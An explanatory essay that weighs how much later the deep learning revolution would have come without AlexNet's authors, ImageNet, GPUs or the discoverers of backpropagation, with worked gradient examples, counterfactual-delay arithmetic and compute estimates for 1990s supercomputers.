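# Would the deep learning revolution have come later without its pioneers or its hardware?

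## What happened in 2012, and what a delay would mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. Most AI systems in wide use today are based on it, but for decades only a minority of researchers took it seriously. That changed after the autumn of 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, won a photograph-recognition contest with an error rate far below anyone else's. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the shift that followed, treats their program, AlexNet, as its widely acknowledged starting point, and adds that most machine learning researchers had not expected it. Nobody can observe how much later the shift would have come without those three people, or without the chips and pictures they used. Any answer depends on what happened in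 2012 and on what "later" means.

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a single number. When the input is a photograph, the last layer produces one score for each possible label. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many examples until the right label tends to get the highest score. Backpropagation makes this practical. It starts from the error at the last layer and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how much each weight contributed to the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

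A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image, so a filter for vertical edges works as well in one corner as in another. It has far fewer weights to learn than a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Even so, large photographs required too much arithmetic for ordinary processors. Researchers got around this by using graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were built for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

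### The contest and the program that won it

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs labelled by people. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, used about 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) attributes much of the contest's influence to the fact that every group trained on the same data and was tested on the same pictures. The organisers gave each picture only one label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so they allowed each program five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the five.

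For the first two years, the winners used a fairly simple classifier with hand-designed features, which are formulas that summarise the edges, textures and colours in small patches of a picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives winning error rates of 28.2% for 2010 and 25.8% for 2011.

AlexNet learned its own features from raw pixel values. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper, describes a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. The researchers trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards, going through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times in five to six days. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the units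 on each card and had the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

Some design choices were meant to speed up training, and others to keep the network from simply memorising its training pictures. Each unit passed on its sum if positive and zero otherwise, instead of using the older S-shaped curve. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one using the curve. To limit memorisation, the team trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network processes a training example. Depth mattered too, since removing any one of the middle layers raised the error on the network's single best guess by about two percentage points.

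Writers quote AlexNet's error as either 15.3% or 16.4%, and both figures are correct. A single network scored 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced the error to 16.4%. The team reached 15.3% by adding two more networks, which they had first trained on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011 (15 million pictures in 22,000 categories), and averaging all seven. The official results list 15.3% as an entry with extra training data and 16.4% as one without (ImageNet, 2012). The 16.4% figure is fairer for comparison with programs that used only the contest's own pictures.

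Hand-designed features had almost stopped improving by 2012. The best rival entry, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. It would have won without the Toronto team, but it was no better than the 2011 winner. The test pictures had changed between the two years, so small differences mean little.

### Three events under one name

"The deep learning revolution" can mean the first convincing result, the field's switch to deep learning, or commercial adoption. These happened at different times and for partly different reasons.

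The first convincing result can be dated most precisely. ImageNet (2012) closed submissions on 30 September and released the full results on 13 October, a day after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a workshop in Florence. Timothy B. Lee writes in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for reading handwriting in the 1980s, stood up after the talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

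Most of the field switched to deep convolutional networks within a year or two. Hinton told VentureBeat, for the tenth anniversary of the 2012 result, that nearly all computer vision research had switched by 2013. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, against 21 in the previous three years combined, and the organisers report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all did. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, and then, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% that a trained person achieves. Nine teams in 2013 had error rates below 16.4%. Oxford's group went from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. These teams already had the Toronto paper and its publicly released code, so their results show how fast people can copy a method and are little evidence of how soon they would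 have found it themselves.

Commercial adoption began early and continued for years. Lee recounts that Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million within months. Broader investment came later. VentureBeat puts worldwide funding of AI start-ups at $670 million in 2011, $36 billion in 2020 and $77 billion in 2021. Those totals cover all AI, so they only loosely measure investment in deep learning.

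A single missing cause can shift these three dates by different amounts. Without the ImageNet challenge, there would still have been a convincing result of some sort in 2012, since DanNet, a GPU-trained network from a group in Lugano, was already winning other image contests. But skeptics were hard to convince. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time of their own work, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Without a shared public test that such reviewers respected, the field might not have accepted neural networks until well after the first good result.

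Without AlexNet in 2012, computer vision would probably have adopted deep learning later, but the same may not be true of speech recognition. Deep networks already held the best results there, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, though those results attracted far less attention. Companies with speech products had their own reason to adopt neural networks, regardless of the outcome of an image recognition contest. A claim that some person or chip "sped up deep learning by two years" therefore means little unless it specifies which event came sooner.

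### Measuring a delay

The counterfactual delay is the date on which the earliest substitute would have arrived, minus the date on which the event did happen. A substitute is whatever would have done the same job had the real cause been missing. The removal takes away one person, group, machine or dataset and leaves everything else as it was. In symbols:

delay = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ) − *T*₀

where *T*₀ is the actual date and *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the dates at which the *n* substitutes would have got there. Only the earliest of them counts. A hundred groups that would have succeeded in 2020 do nothing to shorten the delay if one group would have succeeded in 2013.

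In an invented example, a winning team reaches a result in October 2012. Three substitutes would have reached it later: a rival university lab in April 2013, a company in October 2014, and a hobbyist with a newer graphics card in October 2016.

| Removed | Who gets there first | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | Rival lab, April 2013 | 6 months |
| Rival lab | Winning team, October 2012 | None |
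| Winning team and rival lab | Company, October 2014 | 24 months |
| Winning team, rival lab and company | Hobbyist, October 2016 | 48 months |

Removing the winning team delays the result by six months and removing the rival lab causes no delay, but removing both delays it by 24 months, four times the sum of the separate delays. The rival lab affects the date only when the winning team is gone. Anyone who tests causes one at a time can therefore conclude that none of them mattered. If the two labs had been due to finish in the same month, removing either one alone would have caused no delay, but removing both would still have caused a two-year delay.

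Removing ingredients has a different effect from removing rivals, because a result needs all of its ingredients at once. Suppose the winning program needed a fast chip and a large set of labelled pictures, and that replacing the chip would have taken three years and replacing the pictures two. Removing both would then delay the result by three years rather than five, provided that different people worked on the two replacements at the same time. Each group can produce the result only when its last ingredient is ready, and the field has the result as soon as the first group produces it.

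Nobody knows exactly when each substitute would have arrived, and where there are several, that uncertainty shortens the expected delay. Suppose two independent rivals are each equally likely to need one year or three. Each needs two years on average, but the field waits only for the faster one. It waits three years only if both are slow, a one-in-four chance, so the expected delay is a year and a half. With more such rivals, the expected delay approaches one year.

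The answer also depends on when a pioneer is removed. If Hinton had been gone from January 2012, the field would still have had decades of his papers and a generation of researchers he had trained. Removing him in 1975 removes those too, which makes the question much harder to answer.

### What can count as evidence

All five of Toronto's competitors in the 2012 ImageNet contest used hand-designed features, according to the descriptions ImageNet published of each entry, so the team that came second was not on its way to the same discovery. Lee adds that no earlier contestant had submitted a deep neural network, which makes Toronto's the only one among 21 entries in three years. The nearest substitutes for the Toronto team therefore have to come from outside the contest. The historical record will usually contain fewer of them than there were, because a group that is six months from a result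 tends to drop its own project and build on the winner's once the winner publishes.

Re-running an old experiment gives another kind of evidence. In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published on his blog an attempt to improve LeCun's 1989 handwriting network using 33 years of progress. Exercises like this can help separate the contribution of better ideas from that of faster machines and more data, but they cannot show whether anyone would have tried those ideas at the time.

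The dates of AlexNet's prerequisites limit how early it could have come. Nvidia announced CUDA, its software platform for running general programs on GPUs, in 2006. Li's team published ImageNet in 2009, the ImageNet contest began in 2010, and AlexNet followed two years later. Two years is a short time for a field that had worked on neural networks since the 1950s, which suggests that people were quick to use the prerequisites once they existed. But nobody entered a deep network in the first two contests.

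Finally, the general record of invention supplies a starting estimate of the delay, which more specific evidence must replace where there is any. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people make independently. In a field with many multiples, removing any single discoverer should cause little delay.

Testimony from the people involved deserves less weight than any of these. Fortune (2023) reprinted what Hinton told the New York Times about his life's work: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." That may well be true, but he was discussing his regrets over how people might misuse AI, and he introduced the thought as "the normal excuse", so he had reason to want it to be true.

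### Visionaries or engineers

Lee credits three people who held on to unpopular ideas. Hinton promoted neural networks for decades while most of his colleagues had given up on them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, kept spending on CUDA although investors saw no market for it. Li carried on with ImageNet after a mentor told her that she had taken the idea much too far. Neither Huang nor Li was thinking about neural networks when they started. Lee does not estimate a delay, but his account suggests a long one, because if nearly every informed person thought these projects were mistakes, few others can have been about to attempt them.

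That inference has a limit, because an unpopular idea can have more than one stubborn supporter. LeCun told VentureBeat that he had "very little doubt" that techniques like those of the 1980s and 1990s would eventually succeed. Lee himself finds few design differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The main difference was size, with 60 million weights in AlexNet compared with 60,000 in one of LeCun's networks from 1998.

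Karpathy starts from the same similarity but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, he argues that LeCun in 1989 would have recognised both AlexNet's architecture and its training method, so most of the credit for the leap should go to what had changed since. He credits the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built the image search that supplied candidate pictures and the online marketplace where people checked the labels, and developed GPUs and CUDA. He assigns the "final assembly" to the Toronto group and sees "no single big eureka moment".

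The Toronto researchers' statements lend support to both men. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results would improve if they waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets, which is close to Karpathy's view. In their 2017 epilogue they gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks, but called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient", which fits Lee's version better.

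Karpathy also asks what could have produced AlexNet ten years earlier, and he finds it hard to name any one thing. This is a good argument that a lone genius could not have hurried the result, but a weaker argument that removing one person or ingredient would not have delayed it. If a result needs every one of its ingredients, all of them must be available sooner for it to come sooner, but losing one is enough to delay it. The delay would have been short only if each ingredient, and the people who combined them, had substitutes close behind. Chip makers would have kept selling faster processors every year whatever the outcome of the contest AlexNet won, but judging by the contest's first three years, researchers willing to enter it with a deep neural network were much scarcer.

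## Backpropagation: a method found several times before it was used

The Toronto team trained AlexNet with backpropagation, a method already decades old. Engineers, numerical analysts and psychologists had worked it out separately between 1960 and 1985, so no single discoverer was essential. But neural network researchers made little use of it until 1986. Losing one of its discoverers would therefore have caused a much shorter delay than losing an advocate who persuaded researchers to use it.

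### The calculation on a small network

In a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, the hidden unit sits between the input and the output. The training examples give the correct output but not the value the hidden unit should have. For decades, this was the obstacle to training networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

The forward pass computes the network's output and its error. Suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit's sum is 1. The unit applies the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + *e*^(−sum)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and passes on 0.731. The second weight is 2, so the output unit receives 1.462 and passes it on unchanged. The correct answer is 1, so the error, taken as half the square of the difference, is 0.107.

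The backward pass computes how fast the error would change if each quantity in the network rose slightly. That rate is the gradient for the quantity. Each line after the first uses a gradient from further up the table:

| Quantity | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.462 − 1 | 0.462 |
| Second weight | 0.462 × 0.731 (the hidden unit's value) | 0.338 |
| Hidden unit's value | 0.462 × 2 (the second weight) | 0.924 |
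| Hidden unit's sum | 0.924 × 0.197 (the slope of the curve) | 0.182 |
| First weight | 0.182 × 2 (the input) | 0.36 |

The slope of the curve at this point is 0.731 × (1 − 0.731), or 0.197. Both weights have positive gradients, so lowering them reduces the error. Subtracting a tenth of its gradient from each weight gives 0.464 and 1.966. The output then falls to 1.409 and the error to 0.084.

In a larger network, a hidden unit usually feeds several units in the next layer, and its gradient is the sum of its effects through all of them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, write this as

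∂*E*/∂*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ (∂*E*/∂*x*ⱼ) · *w*ⱼᵢ

where *E* is the error, *y*ᵢ is the value that unit *i* passes on, *x*ⱼ is the sum at unit *j* in the next layer, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight between them. The right-hand side contains only gradients from the layer above, so the same step works for every layer down to the input.

### Why working backwards is cheap

A simpler way to find a gradient is to change one weight slightly and run the network again. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.501 increases the error by about 0.00036, and dividing by 0.001 gives the same 0.36. But every weight needs its own forward pass, so AlexNet, with 60 million weights, would need about 60 million forward passes to find the gradients for a single picture.

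Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A forward pass takes one multiplication per connection. The backward pass takes two, one to find the gradient for the weight and one to carry the gradient down to the unit below. The total therefore grows with the size of the network only as fast as the forward pass does. The mathematician Andreas Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the same factor of three for any calculation built from additions and multiplications, if only multiplications count. Backpropagation saves computation by working out each unit's effect on the error once and using it for every weight leading into that unit. In exchange, the computer has to store the values from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them.

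Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had tried a method that required more computation than backpropagation. The essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on published interviews with the people involved, describes his unpublished "jitters" machine, which changed selected variables by brute force and estimated one derivative per time cycle. The machine did not learn well, and Paul Werbos, one of backpropagation's discoverers, believed the failure had turned Minsky against neural networks.

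### Who found it, and for what

| Date | Discoverer | Purpose | Neural networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson | Optimal control, such as flight paths | No |
| Mid-1960s | Gerardi Ostrowski | Models of chemical processes | No |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Rounding errors in long calculations | No |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Forecasting political change | The idea, but not the application |
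| 1982 | Paul Werbos | Training neural networks | Yes |
| 1982, published 1986 | David Rumelhart, then with Hinton and Williams | Training neural networks | Yes |
| 1985 | David Parker, Yann LeCun | Training neural networks | Yes |

Kelley and Bryson wanted to know how to steer an aircraft or rocket to minimise some final quantity, such as the total fuel used. Each adjustment of the controls affects everything after it, much as each layer of a network affects all the layers above it. Working back from the end of the flight gives the effect of every adjustment on that final quantity. Griewank traces this reasoning to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and considers backpropagation a version of it in discrete steps.

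How close the control theorists came to backpropagation depends on how it is defined. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, calls their work a precursor because it passed derivatives from each stage only to the one before it. It did not handle connections that skip stages or save computation where most connections were missing. Schmidhuber led the Lugano group that built DanNet and has long campaigned over who deserves credit in this field, but the mathematical difference he describes here is real. Stuart Dreyfus, often listed with Kelley and Bryson in such histories, was Bryson's student and simplified the existing derivation in 1962, so he does not count as another independent discoverer.

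Linnainmaa was a master's student in Helsinki. Every step of a long computer calculation adds a small rounding error, and he wanted to know how much each one affected the final result. This is mathematically the same question as how much each weight affects a network's error. Schmidhuber dates the publication of modern backpropagation to Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, but the thesis was in Finnish. Griewank reports that it was only in 1976 that Linnainmaa published some of the results in English, and that he did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients.

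Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, was thinking about neural networks from the start. By his own account, he developed the method around 1971 as a mathematical version of Freud's theory that emotional energy flows backwards along associations. His thesis committee rejected it, at first because they doubted it would work and later because they thought it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He graduated in 1974 by applying it to a model of nationalism, and in 1982 he published a proposal to use it for neural networks. His independence is less certain than Linnainmaa's, because he had studied control theory and his committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who had written a textbook on optimal control with Bryson. But Werbos remembered Ho as one of the doubters, so he is very unlikely to have learned the finished method from Ho.

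Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, started from an existing rule for training a single layer and looked for a way to extend it to several. He later said he had not known of Werbos's work. The 1986 paper is consistent with that, since none of its four references is to Werbos, Linnainmaa or control theory. Rumelhart and his colleagues credit Parker and LeCun with discovering variants independently, so there were at least three separate discoveries for neural networks between 1982 and 1985, not counting Werbos's.

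### Why the earlier versions had so little effect

The first neural network researchers had a technical reason for missing backpropagation. Frank Rosenblatt, who introduced the perceptron in 1958, used units that output 1 if their sum exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, because biologists then described neurons as all-or-nothing. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump. If the slope of 0.197 in the example above becomes zero, so does the gradient for the first weight, and the hidden unit learns nothing. In 1962 Rosenblatt tried to send errors back to hidden units, and used the phrase "back-propagating", but he had only makeshift rules.

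Bernard Widrow at Stanford ran into the same difficulty. He and Marcian Hoff had trained a single layer by following the gradient, but they kept step-shaped units when they tried to train two. Widrow recalled that they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Research on multilayer networks had therefore stalled for technical reasons unrelated to hostile critics.

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published the criticism in 1969 in *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks could not do. The best-known example is that a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit must be off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each input must be able to switch the unit on by itself, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also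 exceeds the threshold, so the unit is wrongly on when both inputs are on.

Adding one hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on solves the problem. Researchers could design such a unit by hand, but they had no general method for training a network to develop one. Minsky and Papert proved results about networks with a single adjustable layer, but they guessed, wrongly, that the extension to more layers would be "sterile".

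The sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the result as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, he argues that the official lesson, that researchers had to abandon the approach, owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and explicit rules. On this view, the proofs left more room for disagreement than people later remembered. Papert also objected to the popular version, comparing it in *One AI or Many?* to a fairy tale in which he had been given a part, though he admitted that he was not a neutral observer.

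Werbos's recollections are direct evidence that the controversy hurt at least one discoverer. He recalled asking Minsky for support in the early 1970s and explaining that smooth units made several layers trainable. Minsky, he said, replied that everybody knew neurons produced ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. But the controversy did not stop research everywhere. Schmidhuber points to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine, who trained networks layer by layer from 1965, and to Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, whose 1967 proposal led to a network with two adjustable layers. The controversy probably did more to reduce the American audience for backpropagation than to prevent anyone from discovering it.

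Slow computers explain less of the delay than they first appear to. Minsky told Olazaran that he had known of Werbos's idea but thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. According to Schmidhuber, computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. But one of the two main demonstrations in the 1986 paper needed very little computing. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to recognise whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, or 91,200 presentations. With 14 connections and three multiplications for each, this required about 3.8 million multiplications. A machine doing 10,000 multiplications a second, which was slow for a large computer in 1970, would have finished them in under seven minutes.

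Somebody could therefore have published that demonstration fifteen years earlier. The cost of computing mattered more for larger networks, such as Terrence Sejnowski's NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text and had 18,629 weights. It also discouraged casual experiments. Werbos enrolled in computer courses partly to get time on a machine, and a researcher with little computer time was unlikely to use it on a method that experts considered hopeless.

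The separation between research communities explains more. Linnainmaa's readers cared about rounding errors, and Kelley's about flight. The title of Werbos's thesis was about prediction in the behavioural sciences, and he gave a copy to Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition researcher, who let it get buried under other papers. Werbos also put the method into an MIT statistics package, whose manual described it, and into government reports that his employers would not release. In 1978 he mentioned it in a journal, but page limits kept out the appendix explaining how it worked.

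Research communities remained separate even after 1986. Griewank rediscovered the method in the summer of 1987, when a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed in about as many operations as the function itself. The paper by Rumelhart and colleagues had appeared in *Nature*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, less than a year earlier.

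### What the 1986 paper added

Rumelhart had the method in 1982 but needed years to convince even his own collaborators. Hinton told an interviewer that he first explained to Rumelhart why it would not work: if all the hidden units start with the same weights, they receive the same gradients and never become different. He then argued that training would get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. He went back to his own rival method, the Boltzmann machine, which learns from the random behaviour of its units.

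Sejnowski tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. Yet at a meeting that year, Rumelhart brought slides on both backpropagation and another learning method, and chose to present the other one. Hinton returned to backpropagation only after spending more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program it. Nobody wanted to, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

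The resulting paper dealt with both of Hinton's old objections. Rumelhart and colleagues started training from small random weights, which made the hidden units different from the beginning. They also reported that their networks very rarely got stuck in a poor local minimum, except when a network had barely enough connections for its task. Adding a few more connections usually solved this problem. They had no proof that this would hold for larger networks, but nobody could have observed it without running the method on many tasks.

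The most persuasive example in "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. The network learned facts such as "Colin's aunt is Jennifer". Each person had a separate input unit, which carried no information about nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right. One hidden unit had learned mainly to distinguish English people from Italian, another to record a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family. With only four test facts, the experiment is weak evidence that networks could generalise, but it is better evidence that hidden units could learn categories nobody had given them, which neither Rosenblatt nor Widrow had been able to show.

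Schmidhuber calls the paper an experimental analysis of a known method and objects to later surveys that left out the earlier discoverers. Rumelhart said in an interview that others had found the method but had not done much with it. They disagree about credit, but both see the paper's experiments as its contribution. By mid-1987, backpropagation was the most popular way to train networks with several layers.

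### The delay without a discoverer, and without the 1986 group

The discovery itself would have come only slightly later. Neural network researchers would have lost nothing without Linnainmaa, because none of them is known to have learned the method from him. Without Rumelhart, they would still have had Werbos's published 1982 proposal, and Parker and LeCun had their own versions by 1985. Even if both Rumelhart and Werbos had been absent, the method would have reached neural network research only about three years later.

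The people who got backpropagation adopted are harder to replace than those who discovered it. The *Nature* paper came sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis and twelve after Werbos's. A working method existed throughout, and at least one person was trying to interest others in it. *backstory of backpropagation* nevertheless names Werbos as the method's true originator, partly because neural network researchers took it up after his 1982 publication. They did take it up after that, but Rumelhart's account implies that the most influential group got it from Rumelhart rather than Werbos, and Sejnowski certainly did.

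Removing the *Nature* paper alone would have changed little, since the same three people described the method in a widely read book published that year. A more serious test is to remove Rumelhart's whole circle, which takes away the book, Hinton's experiments and NETtalk, and leaves Werbos, Parker and LeCun. Werbos had attracted little interest in a decade. Parker and LeCun were better placed, because computers were cheaper and interest in neural networks was already reviving. But even knowing the method in 1985, they might not have produced a convincing demonstration soon afterwards, since Rumelhart's own group had needed about three years to go from the method to a demonstration.

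The clearest substitute for the 1986 paper's demonstration is LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, which performed a practical task on real data. That date suggests a delay of about three years. The delay could have been longer, because the 1986 paper had already made the field more receptive to LeCun's work, or shorter, because he or Parker might have hurried if nobody else had published first. One to five years seems a reasonable range if everyone in the circle behind the 1986 paper were removed. If LeCun and Parker were missing too, the field would have depended on Werbos finding a better audience, or on someone noticing that a numerical analyst at Argonne had just worked out the same method.

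## A 1989 network re-run with modern methods

In 1989, LeCun's digit reader at Bell Labs already combined convolutional layers and backpropagation, the two main ideas behind AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest 23 years later. The field still lacked either important ideas or the machines and data to make the existing ones work well. If it lacked ideas, a luckier researcher could have brought the revolution forward, and losing one could have delayed it. Individual researchers mattered less if the obstacle was machines and data.

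### The digit reader, then and now

LeCun's network learned from 7,291 greyscale images of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). Training took 23 passes through the images and lasted three days on a Sun workstation. The network misclassified 102 of 2,007 test digits, or about 5%.

In 2022 Karpathy rewrote the program from the published description and trained it on a laptop's ordinary processor in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. He believed the original pictures were lost, so he drew the same number at random from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, and shrank them to 16 pixels square. He also had to guess how LeCun had set the starting weights and connected two of the layers. His copy made 82 mistakes, 20 fewer than the original. Nobody can tell how much of that difference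 comes from easier pictures, so only comparisons between his own runs are safe.

Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, as if he had travelled back to 1989 with 33 years of research in his head:

| Version | Passes through the pictures | Mistakes on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Modern error measure | 23 | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 72 |
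| Shifted pictures | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler units | 80 | 32 |

The original network aimed for +1 at the correct digit's output and −1 at the other nine. Karpathy turned the ten outputs into probabilities and penalised the network for giving the correct digit a low one. The network then got every training picture right but did no better on the test. Next he used AdamW, which sets the size of the adjustment separately for each weight and also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. He then shifted the training pictures by up to one pixel in each direction. Finally, he added weak dropout and replaced the S-shaped curve with the simpler units that AlexNet used.

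With about 80 mistakes, luck in the choice of test digits could move the count by about nine in either direction, so the effects of the first two changes could be chance. The fall from 72 to 32 is too large to explain that way. Karpathy found that neither extra passes nor the simpler units helped much on their own, so most of the improvement came from shifted pictures and dropout, which both reduce memorisation. He measured every change on the same test digits, which probably makes the final figure look slightly better than it should.

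A researcher could have tried both of these methods on LeCun's workstation in 1989. The final version took almost four times as much training as the first, so it would have run for nearly 12 days instead of three. The field therefore did lack some useful ideas, but adding them would have produced a better digit reader, not a system like AlexNet.

More data helped too. With 50,000 training pictures, the old network made 54 mistakes and the modernised one 24. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A miniature version of a much newer design did worse than the convolutional network, and many other inventions since 1989 matter only in far larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. His code is public, and *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (Chameleon, 2023) provides teaching notebooks that take students through the exercise.

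Karpathy generalised from this result in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, writing that computing infrastructure and software had limited the field for decades. LeCun (2019) also wrote, in *Deep Learning Hardware*, that the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced progress. One small digit task cannot establish a claim this broad, but the amount of computation used to train AlexNet makes it plausible.

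### AlexNet on a 1997 supercomputer

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues published for AlexNet imply about 0.72 billion multiplications to process one picture. Training triples that number because it adds a backward pass. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so training takes about 4.3 billion FLOP per picture. AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, for a total of about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

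The same arithmetic gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the 1989 digit reader, so AlexNet needed more than seven million times as much. Yet AlexNet's training took only about twice as long, five to six days compared with three, so nearly all of the increase in compute came from faster machines.

Fast but expensive computers had existed for years. ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, could do about 10¹² FLOP per second in 1997. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the same figure, a trillion calculations per second, for the best supercomputers of the time in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

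Programs never reach a machine's full speed, because processors spend time waiting for data. Assume that training would have used 30% of it. Nvidia rated each of Toronto's two graphics cards at about 1.6 trillion operations per second, so AlexNet's own training used about a third of what they could do. One run on ASCI Red would then have taken

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (0.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 19 days.

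A real project needs many runs, since nobody knows the right design in advance. The Toronto entry that scored 16.4% averaged five networks, and training those five alone would have taken ASCI Red over three months. The table assumes 100 full-size runs, one after another. The 1990 speed comes from Moravec's 1998 paper. The 2004 machine is a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives its cost as about six million dollars.

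| Machine | Operations per second | One run | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supercomputers, 1990 | 10⁹ | 53 years | 5,300 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 10¹² | 19 days | 5 years |
| Virginia Tech cluster, 2004 | 10¹³ | 2 days | 6 months |
| Toronto's two graphics cards, 2012 | 3 × 10¹² | 5 to 6 days | 18 months |

The speeds for the first three machines are rounded to the nearest power of ten, so the times could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The assumed 30% use of each machine's speed could be wrong by more. Moravec told the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than twice the speed of his desktop workstation, because the processors were slow to exchange data. A convolutional network would have suited such a machine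 better, since it repeats the same calculation across a grid. But at 3% use instead of 30%, a single run on ASCI Red would have taken more than six months.

Better methods would have shortened the training times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. With the methods of 2019, one training run would have taken about ten hours on ASCI Red and about 14 months on a 1990 supercomputer. Someone with such a machine could therefore have trained a network as good as AlexNet in the early 1990s, but would first have had to discover those methods and assemble a large collection of labelled pictures.

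### Gwern's argument from cheap failures

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, accepts that the right techniques would have produced impressive results on existing supercomputers years before 2012, and that those results would have justified buying more machines. But researchers could find the techniques only by running many failed prototypes, and no one would pay for failures on a supercomputer. The field had to wait until runs were cheap enough for people with almost no funding to fail repeatedly.

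Competition made this worse. When computers are slow and data scarce, a researcher can improve a program by building in human knowledge, such as hand-designed features. General methods that learn everything from examples perform worse, even if they would win with a thousand times the computation. They therefore attract little funding, few people improve them, and they stay behind. Samuel Albanie, whom *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes at length, was still building in knowledge by hand at Oxford, where he spent months adding assumptions about images to his networks. In early 2021, a simple system with far more training computation beat them.

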